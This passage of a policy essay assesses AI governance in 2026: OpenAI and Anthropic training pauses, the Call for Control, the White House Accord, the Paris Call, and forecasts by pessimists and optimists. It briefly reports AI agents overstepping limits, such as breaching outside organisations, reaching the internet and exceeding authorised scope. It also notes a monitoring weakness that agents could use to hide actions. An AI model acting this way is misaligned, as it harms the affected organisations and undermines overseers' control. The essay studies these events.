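In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted cyber evaluations with outside parties and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

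| | When | What stopped | Stated reason | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first halt | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Tighter security after the Hugging Face attack | Yes, and the largest run restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI's second halt | 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | Yes |
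| GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | A public release planned for October | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | No new date reported by early October |
| Anthropic's pause | Several weeks, disclosed 31 August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning, and cyber tests with outside parties | Better alignment and security after its models breached outside organisations | The training pause was temporary by Anthropic's account |

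All four cases fit the definition of restraint, since the companies could have continued, and would have without the incidents. But the cases were small. OpenAI's two training halts lasted 25 days in total, a little over a quarter of the three months that Yudkowsky gave in 2021 as the shortest likely gap between the first group to build AGI and the next. OpenAI also spent the second halt improving its defences so that it could resume training.

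Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is the more impressive step, because OpenAI had a release date and rivals with competing products. But the decision was partly ordinary quality control, since customers who let agents into their computer systems would not want a model that exceeds its instructions.

Outsiders could see little of the pauses while they lasted. OpenAI did not announce its October restart until the 23rd, so for about three weeks a rival relying on public statements would apparently not have known that training had resumed. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI that may be untrustworthy, had reviewed OpenAI's internal safeguards earlier in the year. On 22 October they reported several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting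 its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, even though they had unusual access for outsiders. A rival would want much stronger confirmation before agreeing to pause too.

### Did a pledge or a rival cause the pauses?

In Seoul, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not control. The closest example of a company acting on that promise is OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out Astra reaching its "Critical" level for hacking, Reuters reported. That level calls for safeguards during development too, and OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical, and two days later it began releasing the model with its most powerful hacking abilities restricted.

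A written threshold thus seems to have influenced what a leading company did in its own laboratory. This was due more to OpenAI's policy, which predates the Seoul summit, than to the summit itself. The later halt followed an escape, and OpenAI gave security reasons for it. Neither company cited a promise to a government in any of the reported explanations.

Neither company is reported to have made its pause depend on what its rivals did. This is more surprising for Anthropic, which in February had dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what its competitors did. It then paused some of its training anyway, which suggests that a company's formal policy is a poor guide to what it will do after an accident. However, a few weeks' delay to part of its training would not have made Anthropic lose its position relative to its competitors.

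The most likely explanation is that the companies feared consequences for themselves. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them could sue, take their business elsewhere or complain to regulators. A company in that position has good reasons to pause even if no other company does.

A simple example shows when this motive is enough. Suppose a month's pause costs a company $1 billion and removes a 10 percent chance of an incident that would do $50 billion of damage. The pause prevents $5 billion of expected damage. If the company expects to pay for half the damage, it saves $2.5 billion on average and will pause voluntarily. If it expects to pay for a tenth, it saves only $500 million and won't pause. The companies' conduct in 2026 is good evidence about how they behave when they would bear much of the harm. Agreements and laws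 are needed when they would bear little of it, as in a catastrophe on the scale that alignment researchers fear, which no company could pay for.

### Calls for a joint slowdown

People at the companies began asking for more than separate pauses. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance of this at more than 10 percent. Employees of AI companies also made their case in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

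On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed three steps. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate how fast it advances, and countries would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, while Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right".

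Amodei's position is consistent with Anthropic's policy change in February, since a company that will not stop alone has more reason to want an agreement to slow down together. Anthropic could take only the first of his three steps on its own. Setting a joint pace requires its rivals' cooperation, and probably the government's, because competitors who agree to limit output risk breaking American antitrust law.

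Hubinger's estimate can be compared with the racing game in the first section. In that game, any race carries a chance p of a catastrophe that leaves each side with a payoff of −4. If the other side holds back, racing alone is worth 4(1 − p) − 4p, or 4 − 8p, against 3 for holding back too. Holding back is therefore better once p is above 12.5 percent. At exactly 10 percent, racing alone is still worth slightly more, 3.2 against 3. So an estimate like Hubinger's lies near the point where the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma. The closeness of the two figures means little, because the payoffs are only illustrative and his estimate covers years of work by the whole industry. But his estimate does suggest that some insiders now take the danger seriously enough for an agreement to hold without much punishment.

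Public praise for a slowdown does not show whether chief executives think they face a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma. A leader in either would call for everyone to slow down, because in both games each player gains when the other holds back. A commitment that requires a sacrifice and that rivals reciprocate is better evidence. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's evaluators is the closest example so far. It covers inspection and does not limit the pace of work, but a company that made its own pause conditional on a rival's would need such evaluators inside the rival to check that it had paused.

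### What governments agreed in September

On 21 September, while the companies were debating a slowdown, Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched a joint statement by world leaders asking for oversight. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 leaders as signatories. They come from the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates.

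They wrote that capable AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They made three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents, and countries in every region should have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
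3. Members of the United Nations should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

The last request goes further than the Bletchley, Seoul or Paris statements because it combines an international body, verification and capability thresholds. But crossing a threshold would only lead to a meeting, and the leaders ask only that countries explore the idea. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding, sets no thresholds and creates no agency. The leaders also did not explicitly ask for a slowdown, although Amodei, Altman and Musk had done so days earlier. Oddly, in the first request the leaders asked companies for mandatory testing, even though several of them lead governments that could propose laws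 to require it.

The United States, China, Britain and France, whose governments have the most influence over frontier developers, had not signed the statement when it came out.

Days later the American and Chinese governments also made an agreement. After Trump met Xi Jinping, the White House announced in a fact sheet a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but China's statement of 26 September calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

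Some have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. It is unclear what kind of incident would lead either side to use it, or what they would tell each other. A government whose agents had broken into systems in the other country would have to decide whether to admit it. If the other side is likely to find out anyway, admitting it early may prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, and both sides then gain from the channel. Neither side has to give up any capability, which is probably why they could agree to the channel.

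The Cold War precedent is somewhat encouraging. The Americans and Soviets agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the previous autumn, and it probably did more than the hotline to bring about the treaty. If so, whether the 2026 channel leads to a limit depends on how much the two governments fear what their own companies build.

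On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the arrangement. The Accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

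Auditors need a standard to check a company against. Financial auditors use accounting rules that the audited company did not write. The Accord, as reported, has no common threshold for danger, so an auditor would mostly check whether a company follows its own controls. This would still be useful, because METR and Redwood had found weaknesses in OpenAI's controls that the company needed to fix, and regular outside checks might find more. The Accord also includes Google, Meta and xAI, which stayed out of the larger agreement that followed in November, and Nvidia, whose chips any limit on computing power would have to cover.

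### The Paris Call

On 9 November, Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 participants in Paris and by video, including Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The French president's office published the official text as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) contains the same text and lists the signatories.

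The signatories named loss of control and cyber-attacks, both missing from the 2025 Paris statement, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and "model misalignment". Macron spoke of "real risks to our collective security", whereas his earlier summit had displayed banners about science fiction. The summer's incidents probably explain the difference, since the same president hosted both meetings.

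The developers who signed took on these duties:

- They will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks.
- They will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistently with existing practices and arrangements.
- They will put in place mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and use inside the company.
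- They will work towards a clear governance structure with defined responsibilities and independent oversight.

The developers also acknowledged the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, which is easy when its weights are public. They did not promise any specific action, and they noted that open weights benefit research.

The duty to have a shutdown mechanism is the most concrete of these, and it fills a gap in the Seoul pledges, which critics had faulted for ignoring models used only inside the company. The July incident showed that this gap mattered, because it began with agents that OpenAI was testing. The signatories must be able to stop a model, but they set no conditions under which they must do so. At Seoul they had accepted a condition for stopping but said little about how to carry it out. A company that kept both promises would have a reason to stop and the means to do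 it, but it would still decide for itself when the reason applied.

By the standard of Downs and colleagues, the clause on evaluators has almost no depth, because outside testing that is "consistent with existing practices" could leave every company doing what it did before. In September the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers for a while, and a company could describe a similar arrangement as existing practice.

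All the signatories, both governments and companies, also committed to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight. This is the strongest language in the document, but how much it requires depends on what standards the authorities have set. In France, Finland and the Netherlands, companies already have to comply with the EU's AI Act. In the United States, the June executive order rules out mandatory licensing, so American companies have promised to obey federal rules that mostly do not exist. If Congress passed such rules, companies would have to obey them even without the promise.

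The signatories also want a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, and plan to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format in a public repository. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* suggests that comparable assessments would cut through the cryptic warnings that companies often issue about their own models. The signatories promised early warning systems and better sharing of information about serious incidents, and governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers. However, the signatories agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for international cooperation on incidents "would help, and what its scope could be".

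The passage on liability may be the most useful in the long term. The signatories recognised that laws need to make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders, but they gave no date for passing such laws. In the example of the $1 billion pause, a law that raised the company's expected share of the damage from a tenth to a half would lead it to pause on its own, without an international inspector.

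Critics focused on enforcement. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call lacked enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, did not object to its content but told Global News that without regulators to follow up "it will never work", because voluntary standards hadn't worked before. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's communiqué contains no timetable or sanctions.

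Press lists of the signatories differ. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* ("Countries and technology giants joined forces for AI safety", 2026), a Turkish report, gives a Canadian government list of six countries, ten companies and four research and civil society groups. Stanciuc lists the same six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but has only nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. It omits Sakana AI, which is on the Canadian list. The Call is open to new signatories, so the three extra countries probably signed later, but that would not explain why Sakana AI is missing.

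Britain signed, although it had refused the 2025 statement for being too vague and for neglecting national security. Prime Minister Andy Burnham took part in the meeting and offered the British institute's expertise. He wants to put AI high on the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. The United States did not sign, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* also lists China, Google and Meta as absent, and expresses doubt that the commitments can be very effective without the United States and China, the two countries that lead the AI race.

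The next table shows how little the memberships overlap. It uses the lists published at the time of signing, and a dash means the agreement was not meant for that party.

| | Call for Control, 21 September | White House Accord, 29 September | Paris Call, 9 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Not signed | Signed | Not signed |
| China | Not signed | — | Not signed |
| Britain and France | Not signed | — | Signed |
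| Germany | Signed | — | Not signed |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | — | Signed | Signed |
| Google, Meta and xAI | — | Signed | Not signed |
| Microsoft | — | Not signed | Signed |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that paused training, signed both documents open to companies. They may be more willing than their competitors to accept outside scrutiny, or they may have had more damage to repair after the summer, and the record fits both explanations.

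### Military decisions and supply chains

Trump and Xi met again in November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. VOA reported that Bessent told CNBC the two had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

As described, the understanding is a limit, and observing it would have a military downside. Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council's Global China Hub, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. Keeping people in every decision would give up some of that speed. Liao welcomed the understanding, but thought that commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must remain in human hands. He also said that there are still few concrete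 scenarios showing how an AI error could start or escalate a war, and wanted governments to work these out first.

Nobody has published definitions of terms such as "involved", which could describe a general who weighs every strike or one who presses a button whenever a screen turns green. The understanding is only spoken, and one side's treasury secretary has described it on television, so the other side can be held to very little. It limits how armies use AI but would let both countries build systems of any capability.

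In the San Francisco Declaration, also of November, ten states agreed to cooperate on securing AI supply chains, the networks of suppliers that AI development depends on. The declaration's purpose is nearly the opposite of restraint, since a reliable supply makes it easier for members to keep building. Governments agree to this kind of cooperation more readily because each member benefits when the others are dependable, much as in the game about reporting formats, and no member has to give up building a model.

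Cooperation on supply chains could still help a future limit, because states that already cooperate would find it easier to start on Belfield's proposal to trade chips for inspection, or on the chip tracking in MIRI's draft treaty. But they would have to turn an arrangement for obtaining hardware into one for sometimes withholding it, which is much harder to ask of them.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand on slowing down

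Trump has rejected a slowdown, saying in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News and the Associated Press. On 22 September, the day after the Call for Control came out, he told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as quoted in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026). In Shenzhen he described AI as "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements", and added, "we have to watch it. We have to be careful."

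His government's conduct fits a narrower rule than his speeches suggest. It will not accept international regulators or a general limit on development, but it has accepted talks with its main rival, a voluntary accord with its own companies and, in June, a forced suspension of two Anthropic models on national security grounds. In all three cases, Washington keeps control of the decisions. Under that rule, the government might accept an agreement on dangerous capabilities that left enforcement to each country, but it would not accept the institution that the Finnish and Norwegian leaders want.

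In November, after Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay warning about the loss of human control, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Ansari does not lead her party or a majority, but a few years earlier such demands came mainly from researchers like Yudkowsky.

China has been less explicit about a slowdown. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative called for AI to remain under human control, consistent with what Bessent reported from Shenzhen. It also opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI, a complaint aimed at American export controls. Before the September summit, senior American and Chinese officials pledged further talks on AI safety. The reported outcomes of Xi's meetings with Trump include no Chinese offer to slow down, and China signed neither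 the Call for Control nor the Paris Call.

China has complained of obstruction, and Beijing would probably see a limit that froze today's positions as another way of holding China back, because it would keep China behind for as long as it lasted. American leaders would worry that a pause would let China catch up. Rules about particular dangerous abilities would bind both countries equally, so the two governments could probably agree on them more easily than on a general pause.

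### The five questions

1. Did the parties that matter join? OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training, but they did so separately. Six leading American companies signed the White House Accord, including Google, Meta and xAI. The United States and China are partners in the dialogue and the incident channel, and reportedly in the Shenzhen understanding, though neither of them signed the Call for Control or the Paris Call.

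2. Is there a stated limit? The companies stopped particular work for a short time without naming a capability beyond which they would stop for good. The Call for Control mentions thresholds and leaves others to define them. The Shenzhen understanding is a limit on military use, but nobody has written it down or defined it.

3. Is there verification or a penalty? METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's safeguards, which is more than outsiders usually manage, but they had not confirmed the repairs. The promised evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and the auditors under the Accord, might improve on this if the companies give them enough access. None of the agreements between governments provides for inspection or a penalty.

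4. Did anyone do or forgo something because of it? OpenAI gave up a release and weeks of training, and Anthropic gave up some training, so there was real restraint. Its apparent cause was the incidents and what they might cost the companies. A written threshold probably affected how OpenAI handled Astra, but OpenAI's policy was older than any summit pledge. The government agreements came after the August and September halts had begun, and there is no sign yet that they have led anybody to hold back a model.

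5. Did it make a later limit easier? Somewhat, and more than the Paris summit of 2025 did. Rival executives have publicly endorsed a slower pace, and two of them have made matching promises about evaluators. Washington and Beijing have a channel for AI incidents, and 20 countries want to explore an institution with thresholds and verification. Much of this depends on how long people remember the summer's incidents, and the American president has ruled out brakes in the meantime.

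## How far the record should move a pessimist

The table compares the answers to the five questions. It lists the company pauses of 2026 separately from that year's government agreements because the companies acted on their own.

| | Did the parties that matter join? | Stated limit? | Verification or penalty? | Changed behaviour? | Later limit easier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Yes, though China was outside the testing plan | No | Voluntary tests, no penalty | Companies published policies, and governments funded institutes | Probably a little |
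| Seoul pledges, 2024 | Most leading companies, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba | Yes, but each company draws its own | No | At least seven companies wrote frameworks | Yes, because lawmakers copied the frameworks |
| Safety institutes | The United States, Britain and the EU, but not China | No | Tests by invitation, no penalty | Companies repaired flaws | Technically yes, politically less so |
| Paris summit, 2025 | Not the United States or Britain | No | No | Nothing traceable to the statement | Probably not |
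| Company pauses, 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | No lasting one | Outsiders reviewed some of OpenAI's safeguards | Yes, weeks of training and one release | Somewhat |
| Government agreements, 2026 | Never all in one agreement | Thresholds mentioned but undefined | No | Nothing known | Somewhat |

No case combines a limit with an outside check on compliance. The Seoul signatories accepted a condition for stopping, but nobody can check whether they meet it. The institutes check models, but no rule requires any particular response to a bad result. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work in 2026, but without a fixed threshold or an agreement with anyone. An optimist can say that the parts of a real limit now exist and only need to be combined. A pessimist will reply that combining them is the hard part, and that three years of meetings have not done it.

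The agreements that both the United States and China have agreed to require the least. The Bletchley Declaration and the 2026 channel for AI incidents leave both governments free to build what they like. The toughest government measures, the American suspension of two Anthropic models and the EU's AI Act, came from domestic and European law and owed little to the summits.

### The four claims

The record refutes the claim that governments would ignore the risk. Britain employs a large staff to test frontier models, and leaders from 20 countries asked for control of such models in September 2026. Attention has lapsed at times, as when Vance mocked the subject in Paris, but even the governments that dropped the subject had noticed the risk.

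The claim that governments would notice but do nothing useful is still open. Washington's suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 refutes the literal claim if the model was dangerous, which Anthropic denied. By Yudkowsky's standard nothing useful has happened, because every leading developer is still building. The evidence better supports the part of the claim about racing. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, observe that people often answer calls for a slowdown by citing the strategic advantage that superintelligence would give the winner. They add that political leaders are moving away from restraint.

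The claim that governments would cooperate without binding themselves fits the record best, but with no deadline it can only be "supported so far".

Whether limits will come too late or too weakly is open too, and it is the claim that matters most.

### Scoring a forecast that has come due

Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25.

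The forecast "no binding limit by the end of 2026" has only a few weeks left in which it could prove wrong. If it holds, a pessimist who gave it 95 percent would score (1 − 0.95)² = 0.0025, and someone who gave it 60 percent would score 0.16, which is 64 times worse. These probabilities are invented, as are any below that are not attributed to anyone.

The result overstates the pessimist's advantage, because few optimists would have put "no limit by 2026" at 60 percent. Somebody who expects, as Belfield does, that international institutions will take years or decades to build might well have said 90 percent and scored 0.01, almost the same as the pessimist. These three other events separate the two camps better.

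| What happened | Pessimist gave it | Optimist gave it | Pessimist's score | Optimist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No binding limit by the end of 2026 | 95% | 90% | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
| The United States and China sign a statement that AI could cause catastrophe | 10% | 40% | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Governments miss their date for shared risk thresholds | 95% | 50% | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| Average | | | 0.27 | 0.21 |

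The optimist wins on average, but without the middle row the pessimist wins easily, by 0.0025 to 0.13. The choice of questions can largely determine the winner, so a fair contest needs a long list of questions that both sides accept before the events. No such list exists for 2021. The middle row may also be unfair to real pessimists, since Yudkowsky made no forecast about joint declarations in his 2021 chat.

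### Scoring a question that is still open

Likelihood ratios can update a forecast before anyone knows whether binding limits will arrive in time, whereas a Brier score can be computed only after the question is settled. An event's likelihood ratio is its probability if limits will arrive in time divided by its probability if they will not. Multiplying the previous odds that limits will arrive in time by this ratio gives the new odds.

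A pessimist who sees a 10 percent chance that limits arrive in time starts at odds of 1 to 9. If the summits were twice as likely in a world that gets limits in time as in one that doesn't, the odds become 2 to 9, or about 18 percent. If the turn away from safety in Paris was half as likely in a world that gets limits in time, the chance then falls back to 10 percent.

How far a pessimist should move depends on the ratio between how likely the evidence is if the world is heading for timely limits and how likely it is otherwise. Suppose that 90 percent of the worlds heading for timely limits would produce something like the Bletchley Declaration. If 45 percent of the other worlds would too, the ratio is 2. But signing required governments to give up very little, so those with no intention of limiting anything might also have signed. If 75 percent of the other worlds would produce such a declaration,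 the ratio is only 1.2, and a pessimist who gave timely limits a 10 percent chance should raise it to about 12 percent. A shallow agreement is about equally likely in both kinds of world, so its ratio must be close to 1.

Events with a common cause should not each get a full likelihood ratio. The Declaration, the British institute and the Seoul pledges all came out of the same British diplomatic effort. Giving each a ratio of 2 multiplies the odds by 8 and raises a 10 percent probability to 47 percent, which is far too much for three soft arrangements. Pessimists can make the same mistake with Paris, the missed thresholds and the Delhi summit. Giving each of those a ratio of one half lowers 10 percent to about 1.4 percent.

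The absence of a limit so far is also evidence. Suppose a pessimist starts with a 10 percent chance that a limit will arrive in time, and thinks that if it does, it is equally likely to come in any year from 2024 to 2033. Three years have passed without one. This had a 70 percent chance of happening if a limit will arrive in time and was certain if one won't, so the 10 percent should fall to about 7. For someone who expects dangerous AGI by the end of 2028, the chance is spread over only five years, so the 70 percent becomes 40 and the 10 percent should fall to about 4. People with short timelines should therefore already have lost more hope than people with long ones, even if they agree about every summit.

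The next table combines these considerations in three ways, grouping events that share a cause.

| Evidence | Harsh | Middle | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, the institutes and the Seoul pledges | 1.2 | 2 | 3 |
| The Paris summit and the weakened company pledges | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The pauses and agreements of 2026 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Three years without a binding limit | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
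| All four multiplied | 0.26 | 1.05 | 3.84 |
| A 10 percent chance becomes | 3% | 10% | 30% |

The middle column seems the most defensible. In it, the summits get some credit, Paris and the weakened pledges cancel most of that credit, and the passing years roughly cancel the mildly good news from 2026. A pessimist who started at 10 percent would end up at about 10 percent. The generous column would raise that estimate significantly, but using it means believing that the 2023 and 2024 agreements were three times as likely in a world on course for limits, even though they prohibited nothing.

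The starting probability matters at least as much as the ratios. With the ratios in the generous column, someone who began at 1 percent reaches about 4 percent, while someone who began at 40 percent reaches 72 percent. So two people can interpret every event of the past three years the same way and still disagree about whether to be hopeful.

### What Soares and Habryka concluded in 2023

Nate Soares and Oliver Habryka had almost exactly this disagreement in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, and published it as a dialogue, *How much to update on recent AI governance moves?* (Habryka and Soares, 2023). Soares said that governments were giving the issue more lip service than he had forecast. He thought that, assuming he basically understood the situation, this raised humanity's odds by perhaps a factor of two, "from ~0% to ~0%".

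Soares differed from more hopeful people mainly in his starting probability. Doubling the odds raises 10 percent to 18, but it raises 0.1 percent only to 0.2. The remark is therefore not a refusal to learn from events, although it sounds like one. He said most of his hope came instead from the possibility that he misunderstood the world so deeply that all his errors were correlated.

Soares explained his small update with an analogy. In 1939, after physicists warned that an atomic bomb might be possible, the American government set up a Uranium Committee to look into it. Soares described the committee as incompetent and time-wasting, yet the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, came after it. He said his earlier self had allowed for governments that paid no attention, governments that got only as far as a Uranium Committee, and governments that raced. Bletchley fell within that range,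 as the sort of first step that sometimes leads to more and sometimes to nothing much.

The analogy fairly describes the situation, but we cannot estimate a probability from it, because people remember the Uranium Committee for what followed it. To use it as evidence, we would need to know how many ineffective early committees led nowhere.

Habryka moved further. He was "a lot more optimistic" than nine months before, though he too thought in terms of odds and did not claim a large shift in probability. He now saw ten extra years he had not seen before. He argued that modern societies slow down most industries by piling up rules and costs, and that chip-making, so far an exception, might not remain one. This could happen without governments understanding the danger. Soares thought accidental delay was possible but expected a regulator to take decades, and sometimes a disaster or two, to go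 from demanding paperwork to effectively banning something. He also worried that a new algorithm could make a rule about computing power useless overnight. Both men thought rules based on testing what a model can do would hold up better, and the institutes have since focused on that kind of testing.

They also valued the ten years differently. Soares had watched people fail at alignment for ten years, and the approaches he thought had a chance would need three to five decades. Habryka expected many more capable people to join the work because the danger had become easier to explain. So a larger update on governance affected Habryka's overall hopes more than it would have affected Soares's.

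Some of what they said can now be checked:

- Habryka gave 35 percent to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI saying, within two years, that they would like to be shut down together with everyone else. No record of all three saying so by November 2025 has come to light, which would give him a Brier score of about 0.12. In September 2026 Amodei, Altman and Musk endorsed a slower pace, ten months after the deadline and well short of a shutdown.
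- Soares guessed that the world was closer to an international "speed-limit" on AI, which would buy little time, than to a real pause. Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier resembles this closely, though no such limit exists yet.
- Soares could not recall any case of a team backing away from its own project out of fear. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is at least a partial example. Its halt in training lasted 11 days, which is less impressive.
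- Soares said he would be a little surprised, but not terribly, if governments began taking the problem seriously by his standards within three years. That period ended in November 2026. He had reserved the right to ask for several further levels of seriousness, so the forecast cannot be scored.

Habryka's hopes about the lab leaders were premature but not baseless, and Soares described the kind of slowdown they would ask for fairly well. Soares has since co-written the 2025 book that calls for an international halt. Someone could write such a book because an agreement had come to look more likely or because the alternatives looked worse.

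### Were the pessimists wrong about governments?

A commenter who worked at OpenAI, probably Richard Ngo, made a blunter criticism. The podcast Manifold describes Ngo as a former member of OpenAI's governance team who resigned and now works independently, which fits the commenter's disclosure but doesn't prove the commenter was Ngo. The commenter wrote that "doomers" had been far too pessimistic about governance before ChatGPT, that he and others had told Yudkowsky so at the time, and that the doomers should have changed their minds more than they had. He thought they made this mistake because they trusted their own detailed models too much and expected AI to go very quickly from weak to overwhelming.

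He also criticised policy people in Washington for being too slow to warn publicly about the danger of an AI takeover, and the safety community, himself included, for being too gloomy about OpenAI's strategy of releasing models gradually.

One person who replied conceded part of this. The writer had spent years recruiting for a secret research programme, had taken cues indirectly from Yudkowsky, and admitted being generally pessimistic about policy from about 2018 to 2021, mostly because no policy seemed likely to help. The writer's main lesson was that a well-known argument had proved false. This was apparently Yudkowsky's 2017 claim that no event would serve as a fire alarm for AGI by making it socially acceptable to act. ChatGPT and what followed had alarmed many people. The writer also resolved to give less weight to Yudkowsky's rhetoric where no clear model supported it, but thought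 it was too early to know how pessimistic to be, because governments could still intervene in catastrophically counterproductive ways.

That is a reasonable limit to the concession, which covers how people would react to early AI but leaves open whether the reaction will be useful.

Ngo, if it was him, also offered the rule of thumb that people take the risk from AI seriously in proportion to how seriously they take AGI. The record since then fits it only loosely. Models improved enormously between the Bletchley and Paris summits, but governments were paying less attention to the risk by the end. Many officials came to take AGI seriously as a prize to be won. He had allowed for exceptions such as accelerationists, and in 2025 an administration resembling them came to power in the country that mattered most. Governments paid more attention to the risk again in 2026, after models had broken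 into real systems.

Matthew Barnett, who forecasts developments in AI, gave the fullest version of the general criticism around the time of the Bletchley summit. He argued that many stories about AI catastrophe implicitly assume that humanity will ignore the danger until it is too late. He pointed to Biden's executive order, the summit, and the scientists' statement on extinction, which all came while AI still had hardly any effect on the economy. He expected rules to grow stricter and broader as AI became a bigger part of life. He thought campaigners should worry more about whether governments would act sensibly than about whether they would act at all.

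Some people who had worked on the new policies replied that these policies had taken enormous effort and were no guide to what would happen by default. Others noted that China had regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in 2022, and that the EU had begun its AI Act before extinction was a mainstream worry. Both replies are partly right. Governments do regulate AI without prompting from alignment researchers, but mostly for harms that people already recognise. The European ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent is a recent example.

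Barnett was right that governments would notice. His prediction that rules would get steadily stricter has held up less well. Trump rescinded the executive order that Barnett had cited, and in June 2026 ruled out mandatory licensing of new models. Europe, California and New York moved toward stricter rules, so the trend varies widely by jurisdiction.

The underlying disagreement is about how hard alignment is. Someone who thinks it is moderately hard needs governments to demand careful testing, which they are beginning to do. One of Barnett's critics wrote that little short of a complete stop would ease his alarm, because nobody understands these systems the way engineers understand a bridge. The two can agree on everything governments have done, yet the first can see it as a promising start and the second as close to nothing.

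### Do soft agreements harden?

Defenders of the summits say that soft agreements grow into hard ones, as with the ozone treaties, while critics say that soft agreements take the place of hard ones. AI has one clear case of a soft agreement growing into a hard one. Companies promised safety frameworks in Seoul, and the EU, California and New York later made them a legal duty.

Only the duty to write a framework became binding, though. Over the same period, Anthropic and three other leading companies weakened their promises to stop. If that pattern holds, soft agreements become binding where they require little sacrifice, as one would expect from Downs and colleagues' argument.

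Britain offers the best evidence that safety institutes replace binding rules. It has the best-funded institute and has never passed the rules that the Labour party promised in 2024, while the EU, which did legislate, is less known for its testers. But three or four jurisdictions are too few to establish a pattern. Wilkinson and colleagues also report that the British government turned from its promised regulation towards securing American investment, and a government with that priority might have avoided legislating even without an institute to point to.

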